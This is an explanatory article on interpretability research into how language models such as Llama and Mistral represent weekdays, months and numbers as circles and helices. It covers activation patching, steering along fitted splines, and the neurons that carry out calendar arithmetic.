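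Of Mistral's 18 weekday mistakes, 13 were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month mistakes were one month too early. Its weekday mistakes became more common as the duration grew, from none at one or two days to all seven prompts at seven days, where the right answer was the starting day. In 18 of its 20 weekday mistakes, Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday, often several days away from the right answer, which suggests a preference for certain words more than a slip in counting.

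### Replacing the day

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the activation on the token for the starting day and let the remaining layers run as usual. At each layer, they first reduced the activations on that token to their top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these five numbers to the day's point on the unit circle, $\mathrm{circle}(k) = (\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7})$, again with Monday as $k=0$.

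Call the matrix that extracts the five components $\mathbf{W}$ and the fitted map $\mathbf{P}$. To make the model treat the starting day as day $k'$, they replaced the activation with

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{P}^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(k') - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}\bar{\mathbf{x}}\big),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over all the prompts and $\mathbf{P}^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $\mathbf{P}$, converts a point on the circle back into the five components. The result is an average activation with one adjustment, which puts its position in the circle's plane exactly at day $k'$.

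The correct answer to the prompt "Two days from Monday is" is Wednesday. Monday is at 0 degrees, the point (1, 0). To replace it with Friday, $k' = 4$, the intervention moves the activation to 4 × 360/7 ≈ 205.7 degrees, the point (−0.90, −0.43), and sets everything else on the Monday token to the average. It leaves the separate token for "Two" unchanged. If later layers read the starting day from the circle, the model should now favour Sunday, two days after Friday.

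This is a stricter test than ordinary patching because nothing in the new activation comes from a real prompt about Friday, apart from Friday's small share in the average. The researchers supply only an angle, calculated from the day's number. They average out the rest of the activation because it might contain a second copy of "Monday" that would interfere with the new day.

They repeated this for every prompt and every alternative starting point, for a total of 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months. Each time, they measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A logit is the model's score for a token before the scores are converted into probabilities, so a negative difference means the model now scores the new answer higher. For comparison, they also tried replacing the token's whole activation with the one from a real prompt about the alternative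 starting point, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average.

In the early layers of both models, setting the angle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation on both tasks, with the strongest evidence for weekdays. Seven unrelated points, one for each weekday, generally need six dimensions to keep all their differences, and replacing the whole activation transfers all six. If setting two dimensions has nearly the same effect, the other four contribute little to the answer on the weekday task, and the description could be shorter.

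Setting the angle usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, but the comparison is biased towards the circle. Replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day, which the circle intervention removed.

All the interventions became less effective at around layers 15 to 17, about halfway through the models' 32 layers. By then, attention heads have copied the starting day to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so changing the original token has less effect.

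The circle described so far came from a map that the researchers fitted to the task prompts using the correct days. They also tested the plane that clustering had found in Mistral's layer 8 from general text, without labels. Activations from the weekday task formed a circle in this plane too. Setting the angle there gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to the task at that layer. These correspond to typical odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

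The plane from the clustering also carried over better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the plane fitted to the task at layer 8 gave 0.03, meaning the old and new answers scored about the same. For one model, one task and a few neighbouring layers, this is good evidence that the model uses the shape found by the unlabelled search, and that the fitted plane included some details specific to layer 8.

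Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points that never occur in normal use. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded which day the model answered. The answers depended mainly on the angle, which divided the plane into sectors. This supports reading the plane as a single feature whose angle gives the day.

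The interventions show that the circle carries the starting day in a form that later layers use, and that changing the day there is enough to change the answer on these prompts. They do not show that the circle is the only place where the model keeps the day, because the researchers averaged out the other places without testing them one by one. They also do not show how the model gets from Friday and two to Sunday. It could turn the angle by two steps, from 205.7 to 308.6 degrees, or it could use the angle to identify Friday and then look up the answer in something like a table of 49 sums.

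Mistral's mistakes are also consistent with more than one procedure. Either a rotation that fell slightly short or a slip in counting would produce answers one day early, mostly for long durations.

Engels and colleagues did find a hint of rotation near the end of the computation. From Mistral's layer 25 activations on the last token, they subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration taken separately. What remained formed a clear circle of answer days, which ordinary PCA had not shown. This suggested to them that the later MLPs might add angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do, but they could not find a small group of neurons that did this. A circle of answers could also arise after the model computes the sum another way, such as the base-10 addition that Llama uses.

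## Whether the weekday circle is continuous

Seven points in calendar order are not enough to make a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues use "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that the points in between also represent values in the model, so that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents some value halfway between the two days.

Modell's definition of a manifold, in which nearby values of a concept get nearby points, does not settle whether the weekday circle is continuous. If the concept consists of seven separate values, any seven distinct points satisfy the definition, and the manifold is just those points. If the concept is time through the week, Monday evening must have its own point between the points for Monday and Tuesday.

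In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found that the weekday activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the unmodified weekdays. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. They did not test whether the model uses these small shifts, or whether words unrelated to time would also cause them.

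### Steering along a fitted curve

Steering experiments provided a second piece of evidence for a continuous ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the layer 28 activation on the last token, just before the model answers, and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer. This gave seven averages, or centroids, one for each day.

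They then joined the centroids with a periodic cubic spline. A cubic spline is a chain of short curves, one between each pair of neighbouring points, whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. "Periodic" means the last curve joins smoothly onto the first. The spline passes through all seven centroids, and each centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components serves as its coordinate. Only the centroids come from the model, and the spline formula fills in the rest of the curve.

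Let $\mathbf{h}_a$ and $\mathbf{h}_b$ be the centroids for two days, $u_a$ and $u_b$ their coordinates, and $\mathbf{s}(u)$ the point on the spline at coordinate $u$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two ways of steering from one day to the other are

$$\text{straight line: } (1-t)\,\mathbf{h}_a + t\,\mathbf{h}_b, \qquad \text{curve: } \mathbf{s}\big((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\big).$$

The first averages the activations and the second averages the coordinates. On a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day stands out, while the midpoint of the curve is at the full radius, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

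Wurgaft and colleagues tested 50 points along each path for every pair of days and recorded the model's probability for each of the seven day names and the combined probability of all other tokens. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, and then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that some of the tokens predicted along the straight line were not days.

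To put a number on this, the team compared each steered output with the outputs that the model produces without interference. When the model answers normally, most of the probability goes to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs form a ring of their own. The team fitted a second spline to that ring. For each steered output $p$, they found the nearest output $q$ on it and calculated

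$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is zero if the two are identical. They added up the results over the 50 points. They also checked whether activations that are far apart lead to outputs that are far apart, measuring the distance between activations once along the curve and once in a straight line.

| Task | Departure from normal outputs: curve | Departure: straight line | Correlation with output distances: curve | Correlation: straight line |
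|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The team also chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path bent towards the fitted curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

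The curve is clearly the better path, though the comparison is a little unequal. Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. The departures for weekdays are also small on both paths, since a total of 0.93 over 50 points is about 0.02 per point.

A smooth change in output does not show that the concept is continuous. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two day names rather than answering "Monday night". The intervention is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where the remaining layers turn activations into scores fairly directly. A gradual change in the activation would therefore produce a gradual change in the scores whether or not the points in between had any meaning. Bhalla and colleagues likewise treat smooth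 steering between weekday centroids as evidence that the shape influences the model, which is a weaker conclusion than continuity.

### Steps at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline but changed the activation much earlier, at layer 2. Their prompts were 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. For a sentence about day $s$, with activation $\mathbf{a}$ on the day token and centroid $\mathbf{c}_s$, they replaced the activation with

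$$\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{s}(u) - \mathbf{c}_s .$$

This moves the day to position $u$ on the ring and keeps everything else specific to the sentence. They then measured how the output probabilities and the late-layer activation changed at the full stop. They avoided arithmetic questions for the main test because these push the model to name a day, which could by itself create separate states. The seven day names made up 74% of the next-token probability in the questions, compared with 2% in the templates.

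Equal steps around the ring changed the output by very different amounts. The output hardly changed near each day, changed quickly in the middle of the arc between days, and levelled off near the next day. The same movement at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. When the team steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through layers 3 to 31, the contrast between the flat and steep stretches grew with depth.

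They found the same steps on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, when they steered the day named in the question at layer 2. Steering the answer position at layer 28 again had a smooth effect. The two results are compatible because steering at layer 2 changes the day from which the model must count, while steering at layer 28 changes an answer that the model has largely worked out. At layer 2, that answer can't be read from the answer position at all.

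Steps like these occur elsewhere in language models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually shifted the activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed nearly constant over wide regions and changed abruptly at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Since real activations tend to lie inside the stable regions, Gupta and colleagues used low sensitivity as a sign that a point on the ring resembles an activation that occurs in normal use.

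The team measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. The square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm) summarises the response to small changes in every direction. The team calculated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and at 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The resulting map had seven minima, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the days like spokes, hence the paper's title, *Spokes, not a Ring*.

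The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. On the ring itself, Llama was only 1.12 times as sensitive between the days as at the days when the team counted all directions, but 3.71 times as sensitive for changes along the ring. The same two factors were 1.30 and 6.68 in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL they were 1.01, which is practically no effect, and 1.34. The seven spokes are therefore clear in Llama and Mistral but faint in GPT-2 XL.

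The steps might appear only because the vocabulary has seven day names. Moving around the ring strongly changes the scores of those names, even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to produce one. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 tokens from the output, each day name with and without a leading space. The overall signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. They conclude that the day names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

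They also caution that researchers don't yet know what causes the stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that occur naturally. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats the regions as a sign that models correct small errors in their activations. Its experiments make small changes in early layers and measure the effects in later ones, because the stable regions grow with the number of layers in between. If later layers pull stray activations back towards the nearest day, steps would appear even if layer 2 held a continuous quantity. The choice of spline could also matter, since another curve through the same seven centroids might pass through less sensitive places. Gupta and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who interprets a fitted curve faces the same problem.

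### Looking for something between the days

If the arcs between the days represent something, some inputs should produce activations there. The obvious candidate is time of day, which Olah had suggested.

Gupta and colleagues gave a model sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", using 22 clock times and all seven days, and applied PCA to the activations on the day token. The first component almost entirely tracked the clock time, while the second and third contained the weekday circle. The model represents the time in a direction nearly perpendicular to the circle, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the circle's plane.

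In the remaining 0.2%, early times moved a day slightly towards the previous one and late times moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues reported. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle represented time continuously through the week, with each day name at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees away. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the days by similar amounts, so the apparent effect of time may be a disturbance that any extra words would cause.

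Even a small shift could matter if the model used it, so the team tested whether it did. They took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They then moved the activation on the day token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the weekday circle worked as a continuous clock, moving halfway would shift the time by 12 hours. The average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes).

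For comparison, they took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that pointed along the ring, and applied the rest as a push of the same length. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the push's sign. A random push of that length had almost no effect. The sentences were therefore sensitive enough to reveal a change in time. For Llama, this is strong evidence that the ring does not encode the time of day.

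Uncertainty is a second candidate. Someone unsure whether a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday might be described as between the two days, and the smooth shift in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed would fit this reading. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that favoured one day over another to different degrees, from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to "sometimes" for both. One begins "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop and measured its angle and its distance from the centre.

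As the day became less certain, the activations moved inwards. At an even split between two days, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. Their angles stayed close to that of one of the two days. Once the second day was more likely, most activations (76% to 95%) lay along the line from the centre to that day, and they moved outwards again as its likelihood grew. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For adjacent days, the clusters were too close together to separate clearly.

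For an evenly split sentence, some activations lie near one day and some near the other, so their average falls between the days even if few individual activations do. Because this average would have been misleading, the team analysed the two groups separately.

Wurgaft and colleagues had also found that uncertainty could vary independently of the day. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B questions with additions of up to 20 days, which made the model less sure of the answer. The averages for small and large additions formed separate circles, stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles still passed through the days in order, but the probability was more spread out on the circles for larger additions. In both experiments, the angle represents the day, with confidence represented by another coordinate.

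### Weekdays in ordinary text

Something other than time or uncertainty could lie between the days. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it.

The result initially seemed to support a continuous ring. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clouds of activations overlapped and filled the arcs between days.

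The scatter could have two causes. The text before the day might turn the ring, moving Monday towards Tuesday, or it might shift all seven days together without changing their arrangement. To separate these, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{day, text}} - \tfrac{1}{7}\sum_{\text{day}'} \mathbf{x}_{\text{day}',\text{ text}} .$$

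The subtraction removes any shift that the text applies equally to all seven days, but it would leave a rotation, which moves each day in a different direction. After the subtraction, the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The text had mostly shifted the whole ring, with some change in its size. The activation is therefore mostly the sum of one part from the day and another from its context.

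The search used only short excerpts of sixteen tokens, each ending in the name of a day. Other words can fall between the names, as "weekend" does between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral's dictionary. This eighth point means the arcs between days are not completely empty, but one extra point does not make them continuous. Gupta and colleagues also stress that they studied a single ring, for a concept with only seven named values, which makes separate states especially likely. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

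### A quantity with real values in between

Unlike a weekday, the average of a set of numbers can take any value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution the list was drawn from. The model had in effect estimated the mean and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean).

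The team varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 while keeping the standard deviation at 100, and found that the activations followed a smooth, strongly curved path. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 around a fixed mean of 500 gave a second curve. They also trained a linear probe for each mean. The probes' directions changed gradually as the mean changed, and a probe that separated two neighbouring means worked progressively less well further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues remark that probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would not show this pattern, because no animal lies at a fixed position between a cat and a dog.

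For numbers, a point between 300 and 700 has a definite meaning, because predicting numbers around 500 is different from splitting probability evenly between numbers around 300 and numbers around 700. If the standard deviation around each value is 100, the first prediction puts most of the probability between 400 and 600. The second puts little near 500, and its overall standard deviation is about 224. Between Monday and Tuesday, however, the outputs show only a split of probability between the two names.

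Sarfati and colleagues compared steering along a straight line with steering along the curve. They moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. By the time the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation had become much too large. When they instead followed a spline through the centroids, the mean moved to 500 and the standard deviation stayed close to 100. Changing only the model's estimate of the mean would therefore require following the curve.

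This steering took place at the last layer, so the objection to Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth results also applies to it. Naturally occurring in-between values are better evidence for continuity. A list of numbers can have a mean of 450, and the model's activation for such a list lies at the expected place. Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that fall between weekdays and found none. Repeating their layer 2 test on the curve for means would still be useful, to find out whether the steps also appear for a continuous quantity.

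Even on this curve, the model's activations do not always pass through the values in between when they move from one value to another. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations left the curve that represents a standard deviation of 100 and rejoined it at the other end. The mean and the spread also interact. Adding the curve for one to the curve for the other failed to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread, so the two curves do not describe the whole surface. Sarfati and colleagues note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language than in lists of numbers.

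### What seven points still offer

The spokes make the weekday circle more like an ordinary list of features. Each day has its own direction from the centre, and the distance along it gives the strength or confidence. Such a list leaves out how the days are arranged, but the arrangement is still short to describe, because a turn of one-seventh of a circle takes each day to the next. This description doesn't require any points between the days.

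The main intervention by Engels and colleagues did not require the circle to be continuous either, because it used only the angles of the seven days. Treating the days as separate points also makes the description of a single token slightly shorter, since naming one of seven positions takes 2.8 bits and giving an angle to the nearest degree takes 8.5.

Other uses do depend on continuity. A monitor that read an angle a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday as "Monday evening" would be wrong, because Llama represents the time of day elsewhere and the surrounding text can shift the activation by that much. Fine control would fail at an early layer, where a small step along the ring has almost no effect and a slightly larger one can switch the day. An arc's length has no clear meaning if the spline formula alone determined its path. Researchers also can't use the ring to predict the activation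 for an unmeasured value, as they might with a curve for character counts.

Some ways of evaluating shapes would not reveal whether the arcs between weekdays mean anything. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, samples points from a proposed shape, including points between the named values, and writes them into the model. It tests whether the shape produces only valid examples of the concept and whether it covers all of them. The weekday ring could pass both tests even if its arcs were meaningless, because a point between Monday and Tuesday may make the model behave as if the day were one or the other.

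## How a model adds days and months

Llama 3.1 8B, which learned about months from ordinary text, stores them on a circle. But to find the month six months after August, it adds August and six as ordinary numbers and then converts the result back into a month. Small networks trained only on sums of this kind instead do something very close to turning around a circle, which in this example would mean starting at August and moving six steps.

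### Adding by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern researchers call grokking. The team then worked out from the network's weights how it was adding.

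The network places each number on a circle. With twelve months instead of 113 numbers, each step would be 30 degrees, so August (8) would be at 240 degrees and a duration of six at 180. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. With $w$ as the angle of one step,

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
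$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

August is the point (−0.5, −0.87) and six is the point (−1, 0). The angle-addition identities combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which is February. This matches 8 + 6 = 2 in arithmetic modulo 12.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$. If the right answer is February, it scores 1, January and March score 0.87, and August, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which a single step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, for a total of 5 if the circles count equally. The next number scores about −2 in total, because it is more than a quarter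 turn from the right answer on four of the circles.

The evidence for this account is strong. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Scores calculated from the cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) named this procedure the clock algorithm and found that similar networks can use the same circle differently. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points. The midpoint between August and six lies at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420, which is again 60 degrees. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their average is the centre. A network can compensate by combining several circles. One pizza network got 33% of sums right when restricted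 to a single circle and 91% when restricted to three.

A plot of the inputs would show a circle in both cases, so the shape does not determine the algorithm, even in a tiny network that only does modular addition. Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart only by examining the computation, for example by checking whether the scores depended on the distance between the two inputs.

### Numbers on a helix

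Language models also have to add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the activation for a number $a$ has the form

$$\mathbf{x}_a = \mathbf{C}\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

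where the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $\mathbf{C}$ holds one direction for each of the nine entries. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which encodes the number's position in a cycle of fixed length. The number 37, for example, is odd, two steps into a cycle of five, seven steps into a cycle of ten, and 37 steps into a cycle of a hundred. One circle and a line would make an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Four circles sharing a line make what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

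To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation on that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Substituting the real activation for the right number raised it by 8.34, while substituting only the top nine principal components of that activation raised it by 6.13. Evidently, some of the directions in which the activations vary most matter little for addition. In this case, the helix formula gives a better nine-number description than PCA does. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

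The helix also appears to be continuous. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a simpler version, with only the period of 100, to all the numbers that don't end in 3. When they projected the numbers they had left out onto it, these fell about where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes GPT-J's addition in four steps. The model puts each number on a helix at that number's token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

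GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. More than 70% of its wrong answers are off by ten. Two numbers that differ by ten are at the same point on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle of 100 and the line can separate them.

A line alone would have to be extremely precise to support addition, even though it seems simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the number activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Short cycles help because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

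Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the step in which this happens. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama may use modified procedures. The helix also did worse than PCA on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything GPT-J stores about numbers.

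*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports a similar structure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for each digit of a number. Moving a digit halfway around its circle often changed the model's number accordingly.

Periodic patterns in how a model represents numbers are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period of 10, but a linear probe read a number's last digit from it no better than chance, while the transformer scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). In the LSTM, numbers with the same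 last digit were so scattered that the groups for different digits overlapped. Interventions such as those on GPT-J are therefore much more informative than periodic patterns alone.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues ask whether Llama 3.1 8B adds months by rotating its circular representation of them. They tested the model on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For durations of up to one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

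With durations of up to two cycles, accuracy depended heavily on whether the count passed the end of the cycle.

| Task | All questions | Count stays within the cycle | Count passes the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 71% | 100% | 61% |

On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so a model that adds months by rotation should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". Comparing accuracy on questions that do and don't pass the end of the year gives only a hint of whether a model rotates, because questions that pass it also tend to have longer durations.

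To find where Llama does the sum, the team used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions that carry one piece of information. For example, if a set of directions carries only the starting month, copying that part of the activation from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The search adjusts the directions until such swaps work, without changing the model. The team trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested them on 512 others.

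Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping 8 to 16 directions on the last token transferred the starting point or the duration in 93% to 99% of cases on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps began to transfer the answer, in 85% of cases for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. This MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. For ordinary sums, swaps also began to transfer the answer just after this MLP, in 97% of cases, but the two inputs were harder to separate before it, with success rates of 62% and 64%.

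Directions found by a search might work only for the swaps it was trained on, so swaps between tasks are a harder test. If Llama works out "six months after August" as 8 + 6 = 14, its activation for "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. The team copied the relevant part of that activation into month questions at layer 18, and Llama tended to answer February. Across the three tasks, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Guessing would be right at most 14% of the time, but a 40% success rate still means many failures. For months, the swaps worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly.

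The team also tried the reverse swap, copying the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and Llama answered 14. A model that had rotated to February on a circle of twelve months would have lost the number 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on that circle. Activations from month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 also produced different numbers, even though both sums lead to March. None of these swaps made a month name more likely.

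After a swap, Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, perhaps because sums of months never reach 100 and the activation carries no information about hundreds. If such answers count as correct, over 60% of the swaps gave the predicted sum.

Llama often found the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. In 63% of the swaps from questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the ordinary prompt produced the correct sum (30 in this example). Much of its trouble counting past December therefore seems to come from converting a large number back into a month.

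The team also looked for circles directly, using the fitting method of Engels and colleagues. They found the circle of starting months on the month's own token in layer after layer. On the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. The method uses only the top five principal components, so it could miss a weaker circle. Engels and colleagues saw the circle of answers in Mistral only after subtracting what the two inputs explained. The swaps that returned 14 are better evidence against rotation because they don't depend on finding a circle.

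### An adder with short cycles

The team trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the answer's position in a cycle, for each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to questions about months, the same probes showed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 keeps the sums 14 and 2 apart, at positions 4 and 2.

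The team next used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Setting the Fourier features to their values for 6 should produce June, and on average such changes worked across all four tasks. But the team had to enlarge the features to ten times their normal size. Results also varied widely between prompts. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" and worked well for "seven months after January". Enlarging the features this much takes the activation far outside its usual range, so these results are weaker evidence than the swaps between tasks. The team suggests that the features at layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

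Most of the layer's work on these sums comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. Each neuron computes two values from the activation, multiplies them, and adds the product to the activation along a fixed direction. The team picked the neurons whose output directions overlapped most with the subspace that carries the answers to ordinary sums. The same criterion selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays, and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one of the neurons for hours.

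The next table shows the model's accuracy with either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP switched off. It covers durations of up to one cycle, and the unmodified model's accuracies come from a separate run.

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 on | The 28 off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
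| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons matter on all four tasks, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The neurons also matter on reworded questions, though Llama sometimes did poorly on these even with the neurons intact. It answered only 19% correctly when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. On the hour questions, 17 of the neurons use one reading mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the duration. For example, one neuron in the group for period 5 has a high first reading when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a high second reading when the duration is one more than a multiple of five. The product is large when both are true, as in "six hours after 15:00". Each neuron covers only some cases, but the output directions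 of a group's neurons, weighted by how active each neuron is, add up to a vector that points at the right position in the group's cycle. For "four hours after 18:00", the group for period 5 points at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

Multiplying readings of the two inputs is also central to the clock algorithm. Llama appears to use something like clocks, but with periods of 2, 5 or 10 instead of 7, 12 or 24. The short periods sharpen the result, much as the five circles do in the small network. When the team switched off just the two neurons for period 2, which separate odd sums from even ones, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours.

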